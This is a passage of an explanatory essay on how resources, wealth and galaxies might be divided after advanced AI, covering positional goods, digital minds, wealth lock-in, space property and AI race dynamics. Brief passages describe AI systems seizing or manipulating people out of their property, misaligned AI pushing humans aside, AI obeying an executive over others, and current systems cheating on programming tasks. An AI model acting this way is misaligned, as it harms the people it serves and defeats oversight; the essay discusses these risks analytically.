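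The answers depended heavily on the good in question. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects four studies of this kind, reports that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in the 1998 survey and holiday time among the least. Respondents also cared more about rank when choosing for their child. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, people cared relatively little about rank in health and safety.

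Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, found a less clear-cut division. Relative standing mattered somewhat even for holidays and insurance, and absolute amounts mattered even for cars and houses. They estimated that about 45% of the benefit of a higher income came from moving ahead of others. If that proportion held at every income, a $1,000 rise for everyone would still give each person 55% of the benefit of getting the same rise alone.

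The surveys may not show what people really prefer, because respondents don't actually lose the $50,000 they give up in a questionnaire, and some may have been thinking about what a higher income usually brings, such as respect. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, and that the surveys are wrong about what they prefer. Migration is one possible check, since many people are eager to move from a poor country to a rich one, where they often earn more than before but rank lower among their new neighbours.

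Even honest answers would only reflect what people want at incomes where they still have plenty of ordinary wants. If those wants level off and the desire for rank doesn't, relative standing could account for nearly all of what very rich people still care about. Relative standing could also matter less, because people with secure and interesting lives might stop comparing themselves with others, or might each compete at something different. We can't infer from the surveys which of these to expect, because no respondent was choosing between amounts of resources on the scale of galaxies.

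Rivalry over rank needn't use up many resources. If one ruler has ten monuments and another has nine, the first outranks the second just as much as if they had ten billion and nine billion. They could agree to compete within one galaxy and leave the other galaxies for other uses. Without an agreement, each would have a reason to keep building, and if they cared only about rank, they would demand resources as persistently as two people with linear values.

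### Minds that could use it all

Some limits on human wants come from human bodies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could escape many of these limits and so gain far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They call such a mind a super-beneficiary.

Digital minds have an advantage partly because they would need fewer resources. They would need no food or medicine, and a virtual house takes less energy than a real one. If the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than human brains, and perhaps millions. Up to a point, doubling a mind's hardware would double its speed, so each added unit of hardware would give it about as much extra experience as the last. For such a mind, the value of satisfying even selfish wants might rise almost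 linearly with resources.

A mind designed from scratch could have better experiences than ours. Human pleasures fade with repetition, and evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its chances of having offspring within moments, but no single meal can improve those chances as much. A designer could make the mind's joy as intense as the worst agony.

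Shulman and Bostrom also consider theories of wellbeing that aren't based on pleasure. If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind whose only desire, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied. If it consists of friendship, knowledge or achievement, digital minds could have more of these too. Super-beneficiaries therefore look possible on most popular theories of wellbeing. But all these arguments assume that digital minds can have wellbeing and that it matters morally, which people may still dispute long after such minds exist.

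A mind content with fourteen stars would hardly compete with anyone. But copying minds could make resources scarce again, because the number of minds could grow as fast as the wealth to support them.

Digital minds could also have a stronger moral claim to resources than humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans who were no longer useful should hand everything to the super-beneficiaries and die out. Many people who aren't utilitarians believe that public money should go where the need is greatest and that everyone should have an equal vote. If digital minds had the same moral status as humans, applying either principle could transfer most resources and power to them.

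The digital minds would lose almost nothing in a bargain that left humans with 0.01% of resources, but people may disagree about whether to create such minds at all. Those who think it good to add happy lives might regard a future without super-beneficiaries as a catastrophe. Others believe that morality is about improving people's lives and gives no reason to create more happy people, so they lack this motive for creating rivals for their own resources. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings with stronger claims than theirs.

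If people do create digital minds, humans will need some way to keep their share when those minds greatly outnumber them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that most digital minds live well and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They recognise that many people would object to shaping a human child's wishes so precisely, and that the same objection might apply here. Shaping digital minds in this way would also give whoever designed the first ones a large say in what most of the future's population wanted.

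## Whether shares will be fixed early, and by whom

Competing today for a share of the cosmic endowment makes sense only if what someone wins now affects what they hold later. Large fortunes have often broken up. As Alexander points out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, if a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. Meanwhile, talented or lucky newcomers overtake the heirs. People who expect lock-in think AI could end this turnover. Lock-in is an early settlement of power, values or ownership that later generations can't undo.

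### How wealth could freeze

Alexander was responding to *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. To illustrate its argument, suppose Ana owns $1 million and Ben owns $10,000. Today, Ben can catch up by earning a high wage or founding a company. Once AI systems do every job better and more cheaply than people, including founding companies, neither will work. He can still invest, but he and Ana have equally good AI advisers, so they earn the same rate of return. If both fortunes grow a thousandfold, Ben has $10 million and Ana has $1 billion. He is rich by present standards, but he still has a hundredth of what she has and no way to close the gap.

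Politics might not help him either. Modern states need a strong economy to be powerful, and that has required educated workers who can move and think freely. Those workers have used their importance to demand the vote, and then a share of the wealth. If machines do the work, a state can stay powerful without those workers. In the essay's best case, the world resembles a much richer and more static Norway, with AI in place of oil, and people matter because of what a relative did before machines took over the work.

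The ratio between Ana and Ben stays fixed only if they also save the same proportion of what they have. Alexander imagines that in the first years after the change, investments grow a thousandfold each year and everyone receives $50,000 a year from the state. Someone who invests half of one payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent everything has only the next $50,000. After a thousand years, the widest gap might be between generations. Alexander pictures eight billion immortal, enormously rich people who were alive at the start, and 92 billion younger people who never had the chance to invest so early.

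In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect inequality to keep growing. They think the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that capital tends to pile up in few hands was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers to run them and each extra machine was worth less without more workers. But robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so nearly all income would go to their owners. Trammell and Patel also expect the largest investors to find better opportunities than everyone else. Even a small advantage compounds. If Ana earns 12% a year and Ben 10%, the ratio of her wealth to his grows sixfold in a century and nearly 70-millionfold in a thousand years.

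They propose heavy taxes on inheritance, or a large tax on wealth itself. A tax on wages can discourage people from working, but they argue that robots will work just as hard whatever the rate. If people stop dying, though, they leave no estates to tax. A tax could also change what owners have their robots build, even if it didn't slow the robots down. Some economists would rather tax consumption, because in an economy that runs on capital alone, a tax on capital slows growth directly.

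A wealth tax wouldn't have to be enormous to stop a freeze. If the economy grew by 50% a year and fortunes grew by 40% after tax, each fortune's share of the economy would halve about every ten years. Alexander thinks it quite likely that governments will do something like this, since voters who accept billionaires as necessary for growth may feel differently about immortal people who don't work and stay richer than them forever. So a freeze depends on whether people who want redistribution still have the power to tax once nobody needs their labour.

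### The shuffle before the freeze

Advanced AI could change who owns wealth before ownership becomes fixed. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two effects. Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal. In the extreme case, one country, company or person owns everything. Reshuffling, which they call permutation, means that people's future wealth depends less on what they have now. If Ana's fortune grows to $1 billion while Ben's shrinks to $1,000, wealth has become more concentrated. If they instead swap fortunes, wealth has been reshuffled but inequality stays the same.

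Bostrom and colleagues think AI makes extreme versions of both effects more likely, though they don't predict either. Wages are more evenly spread than income from capital, so replacing workers with AI would concentrate income. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a lead large enough to decide what followed. Rapid change would also ruin some established businesses and enrich people who happened to bet on the right technology.

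Owning a little of everything may not protect Ana's position. She can't buy shares in a company that operates in secret, and a new kind of asset might do most of its growing before she hears of it. She can also lose her rank without making any mistakes. Suppose her diversified fortune grows a hundredfold, while a gambler who started with a thousandth of her wealth makes a millionfold return. The gambler ends up ten times as rich as she is.

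Whether accumulating wealth now will help someone later depends on how wealth is reshuffled. The reshuffling could work like a lottery in which wealthier people hold more tickets and so have a better chance of winning. It could also reassign existing fortunes at random, so that earlier saving makes no difference. People who rush to get rich before AI arrives are counting on the lottery. A revolution or a war might be closer to random reassignment.

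Bostrom and colleagues add that shares could change more slowly afterwards, because people can preserve capital or leave it to their children more easily than they can pass on talent. The arrival of advanced AI might therefore be both the best and the last opportunity to change one's share.

### A moon for the losers

People in Silicon Valley joke nervously that they have only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". Alexander replied in January 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks rule by a few owners is unlikely because most of the possible outcomes are extinction or abundance for everyone. He argues that the losers would be fine even under such rule. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander concludes that the worst case is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's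 galaxies.

The moon is a joke, but if anything it understates how much each person could have. A tenth of a galaxy with 250 billion stars would give everyone alive today three stars each.

Alexander gave more modest figures later that month in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million, and people with no savings can stay as well off as they are now if charity and government together redistribute 1% of wealth. If it grows a millionfold, redistributing 0.0001% is enough. Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so Alexander expects the world to redistribute enough.

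These percentages are cautious in one respect. One per cent of an economy 100 times as large equals today's entire economy, so it could support everyone at today's average, not just people without savings. But the figures assume that the population doesn't grow and that people can still buy what they buy now. Alexander himself expects land on Earth to become far more expensive because nobody can make more of it, so someone with today's income might have to leave the town where they grew up, even if they could afford an orbital palace.

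He also warns that people who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and he thinks it is worth saving for that period. Beyond that, he doubts that well-off people gain much except pride by turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one. No amount of growth will satisfy everyone who cares about positional goods, because their neighbours may still have more. He sees no need to join an AI company to avoid being left behind. Its employees' main advantage is their shares, and outsiders can often buy those or shares in companies that own part of it.

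Someone could accept all of this and still object to the outcome, because people can be comfortable without being safe. The owner of one moon has no obvious way to resist the owner of a galaxy. Very rich people can also pay for campaigns and favourable laws, then use those laws to become richer still, so the initial division of wealth might not last. Alexander shares much of this concern. He thinks coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny elite are serious dangers, and that people should fight them instead of trying to join the winners by founding another software company.

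Dependence on gifts is a related problem. People who live entirely on payments from a government or a billionaire have no labour to withhold, so a government could halve the payments to anyone whose politics it disliked. Epsilon-magnanimity, the small but guaranteed generosity described earlier, would protect them only if the guarantee held, and OpenAI's history isn't encouraging. The company originally capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised any further profits to its nonprofit arm, but at the end of 2024 it announced plans to change this structure.

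A small share of resources could also mean a shorter existence. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that energy eventually runs out, so a civilisation with a tiny share of the endowment has to shrink or end sooner. Other critics of cosmic inequality make the same point about individuals. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one, and extra years of life may not lose their value as quickly as extra rooms in a mansion.

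How strong this objection is depends on how much a person wants to live for an almost unimaginably long time. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Someone who owned a moon as heavy as ours and could turn a thousandth of its mass into energy could power such a mind for about 10^28 years, far longer than any star will shine. Hardly anyone can say now whether they would want to live a thousand times longer than that. People with linear values have a stronger objection, since a free moon hardly compensates them for galaxies that their owners fill with monuments or leave empty.

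### Whether anyone would honour the deeds

So far, both sides have assumed that an owner's shares will still mean something after superintelligence arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, compares relying on them to writing a claim of ownership on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, notes that property hasn't survived past changes of this size very well. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks that people who stop believing their labour will always be valuable console themselves by believing that their AI shares will be.

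These critics argue that a property right is an entry in a government record, and that it protects the owner only if someone is willing and able to enforce it. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. An AI system far more powerful than any government could also take what people own, or persuade them to sign everything away legally. Having many such systems might not protect the owners. The systems might respect one another's property to avoid destructive fights, but have no reason to respect the property of humans who couldn't fight back.

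An AI system that cared about people might not preserve existing fortunes either, because it would have little reason to think that whoever held the right stocks in a particular year should own the galaxies forever.

Alexander has argued that property could survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. He accepts that humans will own nothing if AI systems have hostile aims. But AI companies currently try to train their systems to follow a written specification that requires them to serve users well and obey the law. If that approach kept working, superintelligent systems would inherit those requirements, and the new order would develop from the existing one. Officials and company owners would have reason to keep money valuable, and revolutionaries would have very little time to organise.

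His critics reply that today's systems already break their instructions by cheating on programming tasks. They also doubt that anyone will stop a chief executive who wants the systems to obey him personally. Alexander thinks the executive would find this much harder than it sounds, because he would need help from his staff and would have to go months without being reported.

This disagreement is partly about who AI systems obey when their instructions conflict. In early 2025, Alexander suggested that the American government ask AI companies to make their models obey the government over the company. Changing a few words in the models' instructions could then determine whether voters or shareholders had the final say. This change would help voters only if they still controlled the government.

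Property rights for AI systems might make human property safer. Some legal scholars argue that under current law, humans and AI systems could each conclude that their best strategy is to disable the other, even though conflict would badly harm both. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, they would have something to lose if the legal system broke down. But if they invested better than humans, they would eventually own nearly everything. They might then keep the law but stop it from protecting human wealth, as other powerful groups have done to rich minorities.

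Given these arguments, AI shares are a poor way to secure a galaxy. They pay off only if humans or friendly AI systems stay in control, the winners respect old contracts, and later governments don't tax the gains away. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the shares would pay off one time in eight. Controlling the AI systems, or the government that commands them, is useful in many more cases, including most of those where the shares are worthless. If property is insecure, people have less reason to hoard money and more reason to compete for power.

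### Dividing the galaxies in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, contains the most detailed recent proposal for dividing space. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 and called it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040.

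In Plan A, people are already rich by the time anyone divides the galaxies. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that everyone receives a payment that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In 2040, after years of safety research, AI systems take final control of weapons such as nuclear missiles, while humans continue to make policy. The plan would also address the worry about property, because trustworthy AI systems could stop anyone from seizing other people's claims.

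The division of space appears in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says the team took it out of the main text because they feared that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Its critics say the epilogue distributes claims widely and then lets people sell them, so some people use their wealth on Earth to buy other people's galaxies. It also sketches a scheme to give 10% of the resources to people who had behaved altruistically. The supplement discusses making people wait before they can sell, but calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

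In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors said the epilogue was meant to give a concrete example of a possible solution. In practice, the author would mostly leave such questions to AI systems if they were good enough at philosophy, and agreed that making them good enough might be very difficult.

The epilogue's critics object that it treats a permanent underclass as a tolerable cost of an otherwise wonderful future. They would be glad to get that future, but they don't think the inequality is necessary. They think it arises because people can trade their claims, which the law could forbid. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. As a warning, the critics cite Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave ordinary citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people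 controlled much of the economy.

### Would a ban on sales keep people equal?

Suppose ten people receive ten galaxies each, and one of them, Lena, also owns nearly all the good land on Earth. The others would like a house by the sea, and most of them have no plans for a distant galaxy. If each gives Lena nine galaxies for a house, she ends up with 91 and they have one each. If sales were banned, everyone would still have ten. The critics are therefore right that trade can turn existing wealth on Earth into a much larger share of space, even if everyone starts with an equal claim.

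But Lena could buy so much only because she already owned the land. If all ten had started with similar land and similar claims, they would still have traded, but mostly because they wanted different things. A wealth tax or a fairer division of land on Earth would address that inequality more directly than a ban on selling galaxies.

The ban would also block some of the best trades, such as Forethought's deal between a majority that wants only the Milky Way and a few utilitarians who want everything else. With equal shares that nobody can transfer, the utilitarians would get only a small fraction of the distant galaxies, and the majority would own billions of galaxies they hardly cared about. The critics expect most people to find some use for their share, such as mining it and sending the output home. They may be right, but a use that is only better than nothing is worth far less than what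 the utilitarians would have done.

If owners can sell what they mine, Lena can also get around much of the ban by buying the output every year. The owners would still be better protected than if they sold their galaxies outright, because they could stop selling the output if she threatened them or if they found a better use for their galaxies. If they had sold the galaxies themselves, they couldn't undo the sale a thousand years later, when they understood what they had sold.

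A deeper problem with equal shares is that they are equal only among the people who receive them. If the eight billion people alive today divide all the galaxies and can't transfer them, and the population later reaches 100 billion, as in Alexander's example, 92% of people will own nothing and depend on the rest. Letting parents give galaxies to their children would help, but those children would inherit very different amounts, and someone would have to stop people from creating or adopting children just to disguise a sale.

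The critics are only partly right to blame trade. Trade could turn wealth on Earth into wealth in space, but the division becomes permanent because somebody hands out everything at once and nobody can change it later. A ban on sales would make that first division fairer but harder to correct.

Others think the critics were too quick to assume, as in the scenario, that large-scale redistribution would remain politically impossible. People now accept inequality partly because it rewards hard work and partly because they hope to be rich one day. Neither reason would hold once machines did all the work and nobody could move up economically.

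### Leaving most of it undecided

People could allocate a small part of the resources now instead of trying to perfect a single division of everything. The *AI 2040* supplement mentions allocating 10% at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. Waiting would lose almost none of the resources, since so few galaxies move out of reach each year.

The critics go further, suggesting that governments could allocate everything within 1,000 light years of Earth now and assign each successive 1,000-light-year shell through a later competition or civic process. The first allocation would cover less than a trillionth of the reachable stars. Since nothing travels faster than light, settlers would take at least 1,000 years to cross each shell, which would leave plenty of time to correct mistakes between rounds.

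Allocating the shells in rounds would make the first round much less worth fighting over, but it would make control of the later rounds more valuable. If the rounds were competitions, early winners could use their winnings to improve their chances in later ones. If they were votes, people could copy themselves to gain votes. The critics propose counting all copies of a person as one, which would work for exact copies but would be difficult once the copies had lived apart for centuries. Someone would also have to stop settlers from taking shells before they were allocated.

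Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* takes the same approach, recommending that decisions about who governs space be delayed and that any new global institutions be explicitly temporary. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also calls for early work on the law of property in space. These recommendations are compatible if people design the rules early but wait to hand out the property. Without rules, a delay would favour whoever was willing to ignore it.

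This could become a problem long before anyone reaches another star. *How to Make the Future Better* also warns that a country could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority by seizing unowned resources within the solar system. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If one country captured most of it first, a rival that had been nearly its equal could be left with less than a billionth as much energy, and could probably never catch up.

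The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming any part of space by declaring sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. On 3 November 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation on the right of Americans to develop and settle the solar system under American law. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that it created no new programmes or funding. The proclamation doesn't claim ownership, and Fakti.bg's *Trump Announces Who Owns the Solar System* (2026) explains that the treaty still applies. But when the treaty was written, no country could use more than a tiny part of what it was promising not to claim. Nobody has yet had to enforce it against a country that could build factories on Mercury and had good reason to think that the first to build them could keep them permanently.

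## Why companies and states compete now, and what it costs

Companies and governments may race for advanced AI because they want revenue or military security, or because they don't want to live under a rival's rules. If lock-in comes early, that race could also settle who controls distant galaxies, even if none of the competitors care about them.

### What the racers want

Profit is the clearest motive. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs one of the competing AI companies, published an essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI will do civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. According to Quartz, the essay also calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". His company is still competing.

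According to *Nudging Cooperation in a Crowd Experiment*, some people also enjoy beating a rival even when no money is at stake, and this enjoyment can outweigh the benefits of cooperating when those benefits aren't obvious.

Even a state that wants very little may race because it fears domination. Distrust of a rival's values adds to the fear. If one side expects the other to set up a permanent dictatorship, it has a reason to compete hard, or even to attack, before the other is strong enough to impose one.

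A developer who thinks advanced AI is dangerous can still justify building it by arguing that someone worse would otherwise build it first. This will sometimes be true, but several developers can believe it about one another at once, and at most one can be right that it is the most careful.

### "Competition" and "caution"

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described two ways of thinking about the race in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). Both are based on the idea that AI may soon automate scientific research and greatly speed up technological progress. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is who leads when this happens, because the leading government or company will make many of the crucial decisions. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing such AI too quickly or recklessly, whoever does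 it.

Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI, in which systems pursue their own aims and push humans aside. The next worst is a world in which rival groups already have extremely advanced technology and expand and copy themselves as fast as they can, or go to war, to gain influence over the rest. He thinks it would be better if countries negotiated limits in advance, for example on how many digital people each could create and where they could live. The best outcome would be enough coordination for the long reflection that Toby Ord has proposed.

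The competition and caution frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone who thinks mainly about competition may want faster AI development in less authoritarian countries and a confrontational foreign policy. Someone who thinks mainly about caution may want to discourage investment in AI and build trust between the same countries.

Karnofsky takes both seriously and says he is quite uncertain which is more useful, but he worries that people will overrate competition. They find it more exciting to help the good side beat the bad side than to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, and they tend to be too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company's work can also be very lucrative, and it is easier to fear a country than a badly designed computer program.

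Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how hard alignment is, meaning the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. If it is easy, whoever develops advanced AI first will probably be able to use it effectively, so it matters a great deal who that is. If it is very hard, the winner of a rushed race may not control what it has built. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term risks from AI. Their estimates of the chance that alignment problems will drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. With specialists this divided, an executive or a general can easily find one who supports the policy they already prefer.

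### Seeing contests that aren't there

People may also race because of what the psychologist Daniel Meegan calls zero-sum bias, the tendency to judge that one party's gain must be another's loss when it needn't be.

In *Zero-sum bias*, Meegan (2010) tested for this bias among students at the University of Guelph in Canada, where lecturers must mark work against a fixed standard, so if every student does excellent work, they should all get an A. Most of the students had little experience of any other system, because Canadian schools also forbid grading on a curve.

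In Meegan's first experiment, 556 students read about a course in which 20 people each gave a presentation. They saw the first 19 grades and predicted the last one. Half saw mostly high grades, and the other half saw grades spread symmetrically around the middle. High grades suggest a generous marker or an easy task, so the students who saw them should have predicted a better grade for the last presenter. Instead, they predicted a worse one, and they seem to have assumed that the good grades had run out. The totals and test statistics that Meegan reports imply that 24% of them predicted a D or an F, compared with 4% of the students who saw the symmetrical grades.

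In a second experiment with 308 students, when most of the earlier grades were low, students didn't expect a high one next. If anything, they expected another low one, which is the sensible prediction. The gambler's belief that luck has to even out would have led them to expect a high grade, so it doesn't seem to explain the results of both experiments. People seem to worry that others' gains will use up the supply of something good, without expecting others' losses to leave more for themselves.

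The bias was easy to reduce. In a third experiment, all 368 students saw mostly high grades, but half also read a reminder that the university doesn't limit the number of As. About 8% of those who read the reminder predicted a D or an F, compared with 22% of those who didn't.

Such a reminder would be much harder to write for companies and states racing to build AI. The university's rule was clear, and students could trust their lecturers to follow it. Whether two rivals can both have a good future depends on what each wants and on whether the winner would leave the loser anything.

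Meegan suggests that the bias may be a legacy of small groups in which food and high rank really were scarce, though he says his experiments can't establish this. He also describes an experiment by Marilynn Brewer and Madelynn Silver in which people chose how much money to give to a member of their own group and a member of another. Many gave their own side less than they could have, so that it would end up further ahead of the other side. Meegan considers this a form of zero-sum thinking, but it could equally be a desire for rank. In that case the participants weren't making a mistake, and no reminder would have changed their minds.

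For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026), Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 Americans between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked how strongly people agreed with four statements: when one ethnic group gets richer, others generally lose; non-citizens gain economically at citizens' expense; when one country makes more money from trade, its trading partner makes less; and when one income class gets wealthier, it does so at others' expense.

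People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest (correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.57), even though the political left and right might be expected to disagree about which ones are true. Chinoy and colleagues therefore combined the answers into a single index from 0 to 1, which they interpret as a general outlook on the world.

People who scored higher on zero-sum thinking were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, and also more likely to want tighter limits on immigration. The link with support for redistribution tended to be stronger among people with higher incomes, so self-interest alone doesn't explain it. Party loyalty doesn't fully explain these views either, because the most zero-sum Democrats were more opposed to immigration than other Democrats, and the most zero-sum Republicans were more favourable to redistribution than other Republicans.

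Chinoy and colleagues also looked for sources of the zero-sum outlook in people's lives and family histories. For each step Americans had risen above their parents on a five-step income scale, they scored about 0.02 lower on the index. Black Americans scored higher on average than other groups, and those with enslaved ancestors scored higher still. Slavery enriched some people by taking from others, so enslaved families had good evidence for a zero-sum view.

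The result most relevant to abundance comes from a separate international survey, which asked people whether anyone can get rich only at others' expense or whether wealth can grow enough for everyone. People who grew up during faster economic growth gave less zero-sum answers, but the difference was small. People who experienced growth five percentage points a year faster throughout their first 20 years gave answers about 0.02 less zero-sum on a scale from 0 to 1. These are correlations, and people in fast-growing countries may differ in other ways that the researchers couldn't control for.

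If the relationship is causal, an AI boom might eventually make people less inclined to see wealth as zero-sum. That change would probably come too late to affect the race, because the people who will make decisions over the next few years grew up long ago. Neither Meegan nor Chinoy and colleagues studied chief executives or heads of government, who may think about rivals differently from students and survey respondents.

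People also seem to dislike contests. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* found that people stayed away from situations they believed to be zero-sum, even when this lowered their expected gain. The experiments covered negotiations, job applications and market entry. These findings are compatible with Meegan's, because someone can be quick to see a contest and keen to avoid it. They also raise the worry that people who dislike conflict will leave AI if they see it as a race, and that those who remain will be the ones who mind racing least.

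*Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) explains that aggression may be a sensible strategy when one side's gain is the other's loss, but can leave everyone worse off when people mistakenly see a situation that way. *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements* adds that people who see a negotiation as zero-sum are unlikely to reach a result that benefits both sides.

Managers can also turn cooperation into a real contest. The American energy company Enron ranked its employees against one another and dismissed those at the bottom, however good their work. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that this gave colleagues a reason to withhold knowledge from each other and behave unethically. An employee there who thought they could lose their job by helping a colleague was judging the situation accurately. Meegan warns that publicising zero-sum bias could lead people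 to dismiss accurate judgements that a situation is zero-sum.

### How rivalry eats into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why a race can be dangerous even if everyone in it understands the situation perfectly.

Suppose *n* teams are racing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

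A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so the team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

First, suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, so the extra risk also loses it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions.

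The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, according to the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

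More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, knowledge does too. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because the lower safety matters only if it wins, which is unlikely. Stronger teams then have to cut their own safety to stay ahead.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the danger depends on the gap, *Δ*, between the leader and the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can be no safer than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 90% when they are 0.1 apart and 50% when they are 0.5 apart.

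Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If skill matters much more (*μ* = 6), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. If all the capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from about 8% to 19%, because a close second is more likely.

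These figures are not forecasts. Real teams don't know how much risk they are taking, and they may disagree widely about it. They also feel more enmity towards some rivals than others. Some might prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which the model excludes. The model also leaves out governments, which could require every team to take precautions.

The model does help show why generosity matters to safety. Enmity measures how much a team loses when someone else wins, which depends on its values and on what the winner leaves it. Suppose a team's values follow the satiating curve from earlier, and the total is a million times today's. If the team is guaranteed 1% of the total when it loses, it still gets 99% of the value of having everything, so its enmity is only 0.01. A team with linear values and the same guarantee has an enmity of 0.99. A believable promise to share could therefore make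 the first team much more careful but would hardly affect the second.

### When racing pays

Suppose two rivals can either share or race. If they agree to share, they have a 90% chance of surviving and each gets half the resources. If they race, their chance of surviving falls to 80%. One rival, Arden, has a 60% chance of winning the race and taking 99% of the resources. If it loses, it gets 1%.

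With linear values, sharing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to Arden. Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01), or about 0.478, so Arden should race even though this doubles the risk of extinction. If Arden's values are satiable and 1% of the resources would satisfy them, it gets everything it wants as long as it survives, so it should share.

Arden might also see some good in what its rival would do with the resources. If it values the rival's use of a galaxy half as much as its own, sharing is better even though both values rise linearly with the number of galaxies.

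| What Arden values | Sharing | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own share only, linear | 0.45 | 0.478 |
| Its own share only, fully met by 1% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Its own share, plus half the value of its rival's, linear | 0.675 | 0.639 |

Sharing is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival's use would be worth at least about 22% as much as its own. Two sides with very different ideas of a good future could therefore have reason to share, provided neither thinks the other's future would be nearly worthless.

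The result in the first row also depends on Arden having an advantage, because it prefers racing to sharing only if its chance of winning is above about 56%. At even odds, racing would be worth only 0.4 to it, and it would prefer to share. The two sides could both believe their chances are above 56%, although at most one of them can be right.

Even when Arden really has a 60% chance, an uneven division would be better for both sides than a race. Racing is worth about 0.478 to Arden and 0.322 to a rival that also has linear values. They are more likely to survive if they share, so Arden should accept any share above 53%, and the rival any share above 36%. They could agree to give Arden 58%, for example. But if each side thinks it has the 60% chance, each will demand at least 53%. Those demands add up to at least 106%, so no division can satisfy both.

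### The case for racing

So far, Arden has been able to choose between racing and sharing. Advocates of racing can reply that sharing often isn't possible. If one side holds back while the other keeps racing, the careful side may lose.

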